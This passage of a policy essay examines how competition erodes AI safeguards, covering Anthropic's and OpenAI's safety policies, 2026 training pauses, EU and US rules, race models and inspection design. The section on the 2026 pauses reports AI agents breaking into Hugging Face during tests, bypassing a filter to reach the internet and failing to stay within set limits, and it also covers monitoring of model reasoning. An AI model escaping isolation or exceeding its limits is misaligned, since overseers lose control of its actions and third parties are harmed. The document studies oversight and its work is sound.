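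Even very good automatic checks wouldn't satisfy an inspectability rule, because software can pass tests without anyone understanding its design. Sumner argues that his team still understands Bun because the Rust code closely resembles the Zig code they already knew. That advantage of translation is missing when an AI system writes something new. The developers at Atomic Object's client lost some of their shared understanding of their software within months, although their AI reviewer was catching bugs well.

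### Where standards still require a traceable check

In some industries, firms can't decide for themselves how to check their software. Developers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as a way to show that software can be certified. For all but the less critical software, they must be able to trace the source code to written requirements. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must verify that the code meets those requirements. A tool can replace one of these checks, but if nobody verifies its output, the developer must first qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable for that job.

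Software companies have mostly skipped that last step when they let AI reviewers approve code. The step would be difficult to apply to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question and whose maker may replace it within months. An aircraft maker can't skip it to get ahead of a rival, because it needs the FAA's certificate. But even this kind of check compares code only with its requirements, and code that met the requirements for MCAS would still have relied on a single faulty sensor.

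## AI companies' pledges and governments' AI rules under competition

No federal agency has to approve an AI model before an American company trains or releases it, whereas the FAA must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it. The main limits on the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have been promises that their developers write, publish and can change. These promises mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not engineering designs. But the companies that made them are also likely to build the strongest design generators, and caution slows them down while a rival may not take the same care.

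### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's own changelog describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

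Anthropic hoped that its pledge would start a "race to the top", in which rivals competed to have better safeguards. This partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which includes programs called classifiers that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had been adjusting the rules well before it dropped the pledge.

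| Version | Main loosening | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three, and general requirements in place of some fixed numbers | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None listed |
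| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional pledge to pause | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that a three-month schedule made its teams run frequent tests instead of better ones. It defended the May 2025 change, made the same month it activated level 3, by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger came from many people using an unguarded one. As with the pressure vessel code, the organisation that wrote the rule also supplied the evidence for relaxing it. But Anthropic could change its policy alone, whereas manufacturers and state inspectors had a say in ASME's code.

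Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for removing the pledge. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. The second reason is an anti-regulatory political climate. The third is that the higher levels require safeguards that no company could put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strongest standard for protecting a model against theft "currently not possible".

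Version 3.0 describes the difficulty as a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument about the two chip makers, but Anthropic also thinks its own presence at the frontier makes the industry safer, a belief any company can hold about itself. On that view, falling behind would itself be a harm. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic named "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as the causes.

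By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced the situation it feared, and it had met the third level at reasonable cost. It removed the pledge because of a cost it expected later. According to the announcement, Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the pledge and defining the higher levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet. Because it relaxed the rule openly instead, outsiders could at least see what had changed.

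In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Others expect Anthropic to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

The new policy keeps three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
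- If all its leading rivals can show strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case where competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

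### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". According to Fortune (2025), critics singled out that line.

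The clause is narrower than the quotation suggests. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to prove this.

Even so, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a comparable system. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI normally requires 8, and a rival releases a comparable system whose safeguards score 3. OpenAI could then go as low as 4. The condition on overall risk protects less than it seems to, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less danger than the first. Each later company could truthfully make that argument, including one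 whose safeguards would have been unacceptable a year earlier.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, advised by an internal safety group. That group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a release is safe enough, so a rival's conduct could lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the clause. The clause still has an advantage over a secret exception, because OpenAI would have to tell the public when it used the clause.

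### The pauses of 2026

After these two changes, a reader might have expected both companies to race. Instead, both held back work in the second half of 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It was also rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version had promised an update before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. A rival with the same number of chips and no monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more work.

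In September, Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and had queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which, according to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its set limits. Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

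Each of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. Restraint is cheaper at such a moment, because customers, journalists and officials are watching, and a company that carried on as before could lose more than the time it saved. Whether the restraint lasts once attention moves on is harder to tell, but OpenAI's had not disappeared by late November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes several lasting changes:

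- Frontier models train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation.
- Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, to test whether the isolation works.
- OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models that can operate tools.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and the post still lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company has held back. The changes may not survive competition, since OpenAI wrote them and can revise them. But undoing a rebuild of its research systems would cost a company money, unlike withdrawing a promise.

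OpenAI also aims to keep model reasoning readable, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch. But it reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Anthropic's latest delay is more informative because no incident caused it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI progress. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He says the delay was meant to improve the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He calls six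 weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risk factors in its stock market listing document. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading in November. The article accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day. If investors did not see the delay as costly, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution was expensive.

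A less noticed case may be a better example. The same article reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would fit the new policy's promise to delay while ahead. It would also show the promise's limit, because each month of delay shrinks the lead the promise depends on.

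Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. An outsider with access to the company's systems could check both the exemption and the start dates. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to the news agency ANI. They would resemble the inspectors whom the NRC stations at nuclear plants. But because they would be there by invitation, they could only report and could be asked to leave, whereas the NRC can shut a plant down.

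Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation, and Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued in September that the industry must slow its capability gains. On the same day as the sequel, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made the decision without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

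OpenAI's proposal would need a common measure of progress, and the company suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on thresholds and on what each developer must show before crossing them. To cross the first, a developer would have to show that it can monitor the model reliably, which is close to an inspectability rule. Perplexity scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text, and later training can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions. OpenAI therefore proposes using other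 tests as well.

### The European duties that moved to 2027 and 2028

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an inspectability rule than any company's pledge does. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for decisions about jobs, loans or policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires makers to design such a system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also receive instructions that cover its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. They must also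 stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

These duties concern how a system behaves in use, so they would probably not cover most design generators. An AI system that controls the safety valve of a pressure vessel could count as high-risk, while one that designed the vessel probably would not. Article 14 also has the weakness seen in the customer-support company's pull requests. It can require that a person be able to understand and override an output, but it is hard to establish that a busy person does so.

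The duties for uses such as hiring and lending were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review. The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance would not be ready in time.

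That argument has some force. ASME wrote its boiler code before states turned it into law, so manufacturers knew what inspectors would look for. The EU passed its law first, and firms would have had to meet broad phrases like "sufficiently transparent" without a standard to explain them. However, many large companies had wanted a delay for their own reasons. In an open letter of July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause and warned that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. More than 120 civil society organisations opposed the wider package that November, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The Commission had itself tied its AI plans to competitiveness in April 2025, when it declared that Europe should become a global leader in AI.

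The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Each month that the duties are delayed therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. A firm with an exempt system will have a reason to describe each update as minor, much as Boeing had a reason to keep the 737 MAX close to its predecessors.

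The Omnibus postponed the duties without repealing them, so it is too early to call the European rule a failure. The standards should be ready well before December 2027. If they are, and companies still ask for another postponement, unfinished standards will no longer be a good explanation.

### An American accord and state laws

In the United States, the federal government has mostly argued against binding rules. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order on American leadership in AI that treated existing safeguards as barriers. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters had warned that without the ban the country would lose the AI race to China.

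On September 29, 2026, after the summer's incidents, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police" in which the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still reveal that a company had abandoned its own rules, which is more than the public could learn from Anthropic's pretraining schedule. But a company that leaves the accord or chooses a lenient auditor faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and shipowners showed how easily a firm can find a lenient certifier.

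Some US states have instead passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Developers may not make materially false statements about following their frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

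SB 53 lets a company relax its rules as long as it does so openly. A developer could still do what Anthropic did in February, but it could not quietly stop following its framework. A million-dollar penalty is also small compared with the value of a few months' lead. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the penalties may not apply to the more ambitious promises in its scaling policy. Companies that expect the state to hold them to whatever they publish have a reason to promise less in the document the law covers.

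### Whether speed repays the lost safeguards

The argument for loosening AI rules usually rests on national rivalry. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting policy the Regulation Sacrifice. It rests on the view that each month gained through faster development helps national security more than oversight would by reducing risk.

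He accepts the goal of national security but argues that the policy fails to achieve it. The policy depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that racing makes a country safer. He disputes the first by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears within months, a country that gave up its safeguards to get it has made a bad trade, because its rivals then have the same dangerous capabilities and nobody has the safeguards.

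Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, gives a compatible figure, saying that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a short lead may still be valuable. The strongest argument for speed is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for this at a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one.

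Suppose an American company develops AI that doubles the speed of its research nine months before a Chinese company does. By the time the Chinese company reaches that point, the American one has made eighteen months of progress at the old pace. If the Chinese company's research then also doubles in speed, it stays nine months behind, but the gap in capability is twice as large. A government that feared what an authoritarian state would do with such a system might accept a good deal of risk to have that lead. Abiri's percentages come from a period before AI could speed up research in this way, so they can't rule out this scenario.

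But the same arithmetic also supports safeguards, because reviewers would have half as long to examine each step of progress when a mistake could do the most damage. Abiri argues that competition over such systems would push each country to deploy AI it can't control.

His argument that regulation costs little is weaker. As he acknowledges, much of the research on the question concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and he credits them with helping to create Tesla and BYD. But a car company's foreign rivals must meet the same emission limits in the same market. An AI developer that slows down alone has no such protection, and OpenAI reports slower releases and heavy monitoring costs.

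Safeguards also differ in how they affect competition. Better protection of a model's weights takes time, as Anthropic's delay shows, but it also protects the developer's lead, since a thief who copied the weights could wipe out a nine-month advantage in a day. A country that skipped this safeguard to move faster could end up further behind. Monitoring and human review make accidents less likely but don't protect the lead, and a rival that omits them saves money and time.

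An inspectability rule belongs with the second group, because its burden recurs with every design. If the leader again has a nine-month lead and the rival's pace doesn't change, a rule that slowed the leader's progress by 10% would use up the lead in seven and a half years, and one that slowed it by 25% would use it up in three. If the rival advances mainly by copying the leader, it slows down too, and the lead lasts longer. So even without an agreement with its rivals, a government could keep a mildly burdensome rule for some time, but not a very burdensome one.

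Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), who wants much more caution, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would need an agreement with China. If talks failed, he thinks it should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

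## What enforcement would have to do

The agreement with China that Lifland wants would last only if breaking it left a country worse off than keeping it. The same is true of an inspectability rule between two rival firms. A small game shows how often an inspector would have to catch a firm that broke the rule for the rule to last. The game's numbers are invented, so they show how the conditions interact but don't describe any real market.

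### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell competing products, and each earns 50 as long as both keep the restriction. If only one firm drops it, that firm takes 20 of the other's earnings by selling a better design. This amount, *s*, grows with the performance gap, because a bigger advantage attracts more customers. The firm also expects to lose an amount *a*, here 10, to accidents, since nobody can check its designs for faults. If both firms drop the restriction, neither gains customers and both bear the expected accident loss. The table shows what one firm earns.

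| | Rival keeps the restriction | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the restriction | 50 | 30 |
| Firm drops it | 60 | 40 |

Dropping the restriction earns 10 more whatever the rival does, so both firms end up with 40 instead of 50.

If an inspector catches a violator with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, the violator gains *s* − *a* from breaking the rule and loses *pF* on average. Complying is therefore better only if *pF* is greater than *s* − *a*, which is 10 here. If the penalty is 40, the inspector has to catch more than a quarter of violators.

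No firm can pay more than it has, so the harshest realistic penalty takes everything the firm would have earned, for example by banning its product. If the rival complies, a violator can expect 60 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 50 it would earn by complying once *p* exceeds 1/6. If the rival has already dropped the restriction, a violator can expect 40 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 30 it would earn by complying once *p* exceeds 1/4. A ban deters less in the second case because the firm would lose 40 rather than 60.

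| Earnings a lone violator takes from its rival (*s*) | Detection rate that keeps a firm complying | Detection rate that brings it back once its rival has left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 30 | 2/7 (29%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 40 | 3/8 (38%) | 3/4 (75%) |
| 50 | 4/9 (44%) | No rate is high enough |

A wider performance gap requires better detection, and compliance is harder to restore than to maintain. With *s* at 40, an inspector who catches half of all violators can keep two firms complying, but can't get them to comply again once both have stopped. With *s* at 50, a firm earns nothing if it complies while its rival doesn't, so even certain detection can't make compliance the better choice. A government therefore needs inspectors in place before the rule takes effect, because the effects of weak enforcement in the first year could be very hard to undo.

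The regulator can also reduce *s* by giving reviewers better tools, which would narrow the performance gap. If *s* fell below 10, dropping the restriction wouldn't be worthwhile even without an inspector.

Inspectors' mistakes make compliance less attractive. If 5% of complying firms lose everything because an inspector wrongly finds their designs too obscure, compliance is worth 47.5 instead of 50, and the lowest threshold rises from 17% to 21%. A vague standard for what counts as inspectable would make such mistakes more likely and weaken the incentive to comply.

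### What research on races adds

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if organisations carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures, their estimate was no higher than 10%. These figures are averages of opinion, but they suggest that the experts think the problem is at least partly manageable.

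In the standard model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster rises with the amount of safety it gave up. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if cutting corners matters more than skill. The danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

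The teams in that model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so its result may not count against inspectors who publish what they find. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, *g*. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model has no regulator, so the firms' only reasons for restraint are the risk of disaster and how the rival might react.

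Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research therefore adds (1 − *g*)α to its growth. If both race, each adds only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm's progress cuts into the other's profit. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with these two amounts:

- If the risk is below the smaller amount, the firms race, and restraint can't last.
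- If it is between the two, racing and restraint are both stable, so the firms may settle into either.
- If it is above the larger amount, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

In one example, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, so both firms would be better off if both showed restraint. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. As in the game with an inspector, firms that already comply have reason to continue, but once they have stopped, no firm has reason to resume complying on its own.

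Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. If a firm doing safety research advances at half of top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When racing and restraint are both possible, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could shorten the delay. For design generators, the corresponding delay is the time a firm can use unrestricted designs internally before anything reaches a customer.

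The two models together suggest that an inspector should quickly publish whether each firm is complying, so that rivals don't drop the rule out of suspicion. Rivals don't need to know how good each firm's unreleased designs are, and that information could show a leader how much safety to give up.

Both models treat restraint as each rival's own choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares that with a common rule. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes their AI more capable. Each wants to reach the most powerful systems first, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. When they race, they put half their computing power into capability research and get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise their joint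 profit, lengthens that period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model isn't evidence that racing is that dangerous. When Gan uses 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The share of the gap explained by the contest for commercial leadership, averaged over two ways of calculating it, falls from 65% to 44%.

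Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed. Its audits might push labs to do more safety work. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power in the model, the labs respond by putting more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Reactor owners similarly used their spare margin to run their plants at higher power. An inspectability rule might lose some of its benefit in the same way if firms used safer designs to justify riskier applications.

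### An experiment with real players

Game theory assumes that players calculate well, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Players were paired as rival companies, and in each round both chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more for that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

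A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who always chose that option, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At 60%, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 units each, and two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 27 each. But a player who always chose safe development against an opponent who always chose unsafe development could expect only about 5. So, as in the game with two firms, neither side would gain by being the first to return to safety.

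| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group is harder to compare with the others because the experimenters added it later and recruited a different mix of nationalities.

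The finding in the title comes from an additional, unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

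There is better evidence that players copied each other. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Companies have lawyers and boards, so they might respond quite differently from people playing for £2. But if they behave similarly, a regulator should act on the first visible violation, before rivals match it.

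### What an inspector could check

An inspector could examine the finished design, the generator that produced it, or the firm's development process. These options differ in how much the inspector must rely on the firm's own account.

| Object of the check | What an outsider can confirm without trusting the maker | How a firm could get round the check |
|---|---|---|
| Finished design | Whether the product matches the design on file and whether an independent reviewer can predict what it does | Keep the design away from inspectors, or change it after approval |
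| Generator | Whether the copy on show refuses forbidden designs | Use another copy |
| Design process | Very little, because the firm writes the records | Write the records afterwards |

The finished design is the best place for inspectors to start. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its wiring, or read the DNA of an engineered microbe. For software, an inspector can build the program from the reviewed code and compare the result with the program on sale, provided the firm has ensured that the same code always produces the same file.

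A product can match its file without anyone understanding how the product works. To test understanding, an inspector could give the file to a reviewer whom the firm didn't choose, allow a fixed number of hours, and ask for predictions of how the product will behave under ten conditions. The inspector would then test the product under those conditions, so a firm couldn't pass just by signing a form. The circuits that Zhou and Sengupta's language model wrote for pixelated layouts could help a reviewer make such predictions. The test would still miss faults that appear only under other conditions, so the inspector should include failures of sensors, power and nearby parts among the ten.

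Nobody has time to do this for every product, but random checks may be enough. If 5% of a firm's designs break the rule, the probability that 28 random checks all miss is 0.95<sup>28</sup>, or about 24%. So 28 checks catch the firm about 76% of the time, just above the 75% needed in the game when *s* is 40 and the rival has already left. Keeping a complying firm from breaking the rule takes only 10 checks in the same case, and 4 if *s* is 20. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they see, 55 checks are needed instead of 28.

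A firm could evade random sampling by breaking the rule only in its most profitable product, which a sample of hundreds of designs would probably miss. Inspectors should therefore check best-selling products every time and sample the rest. Rivals can help too, since they lose *s* to a violator and can buy its product and take it apart. In the insulin case, the leader of a rival team showed from published data that the San Francisco group had used a forbidden plasmid.

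Inspecting the generator once adds little, since the firm can switch its mode afterwards. Inspection would be more useful if the generator ran only on computers that the inspector monitored, and if it signed every design it produced. Products without a valid signature would then be suspect. But this works only for generators that the inspector knows about, and the genetic algorithms that shape pixelated radio parts can be ordinary programs on ordinary computers.

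Records of the design process are the weakest evidence, but they help after an accident, when investigators want to know who approved what. Falsifying them in advance also means involving employees who might reveal it. A regulator could make the records more reliable by requiring firms to file them with an outside body during the work, so that nobody could rewrite them later.

A rule that applied only to AI-generated designs would be hard to enforce, because an inspector usually can't tell from a finished part who or what designed it. A rule that applied to every design of a given type would avoid this problem, but it would also burden human engineers whose designs nobody had worried about, and they would have a reason to oppose it.

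### Where inspection fails

Inspection works best when a physical product has to pass a point that the government controls, such as a port or a building site, and software often doesn't. A company can run a program on a server abroad and sell access to it, which leaves customs officers nothing to stop at the border. It can also change the program an hour after an inspector approves it. Governments would have to act through the customers, for example by forbidding banks, hospitals and airlines to use uncertified software. Governments already inspect these organisations, but they don't inspect individuals who download a program.

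Limits on military designs would be even harder to enforce, because the government enforcing them would also be the customer. States commonly exempt their armed forces from civilian safety laws, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. No state would readily show a rival how its weapons work. Arms-control inspectors have been able to count missiles, but counting them wouldn't show whether anyone understands their guidance software.

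Rivals might restrain each other without inspections by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss this as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. For the threat to work, security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the work. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. The threat of sabotage would also do little to enforce an inspectability rule, because a spy who discovers that a rival has a powerful new design doesn't learn whether the rival's engineers understand it.

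Governments can't use control over market access to regulate designs that a firm never sells. A manufacturer can build machines for its own factory, a data-centre operator can design its own chips, and an AI company can use unreviewed software to train its next model. Other rules cover some of these cases. The pressure vessel code applies where a vessel stands, so it covers vessels that owners build for their own use, and workplace inspectors can enter factories. Nobody has a comparable right to enter an AI company and read its internal code. This gap matters because internal tools can give a firm a lead long before the lead is visible in its products.

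### Certifying countries instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met international standards. National regulators would inspect individual firms. Members could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from them. The proposal borrows from the international regulation of shipping and aviation, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

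In the game, this replaces the detection rate with the share of a firm's earnings that comes from certified markets, because an uncertified country's firms lose those markets whether or not anyone catches them individually. If *s* is 20 and the rival complies, a violator earns 60 in total and gains nothing by violating once more than a sixth of that comes from certified countries. If *s* is 40 and the rival has already left, the share must exceed three quarters. A few large economies could therefore protect a rule with a small performance gap, much as the United States did with double hulls, but a rule with a large gap would need almost every major market.

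Compliance would be harder to check than under port state control, because a customs officer can't see whether an AI system helped design a pump in the way a port inspector can see whether a tanker has two hulls. Officials would have to rely on the country's certificate, so honest firms in an uncertified country would lose their markets along with the others. The organisation might also be reluctant to withdraw certification from a powerful member. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

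Any large economy could block this by staying out, since its market would give uncertified firms somewhere to sell. An exporting country could also challenge the import ban at the World Trade Organization, where the importing government would have to show that the ban protects safety and isn't disguised favouritism toward its own firms.

### Treaties that monitor chips

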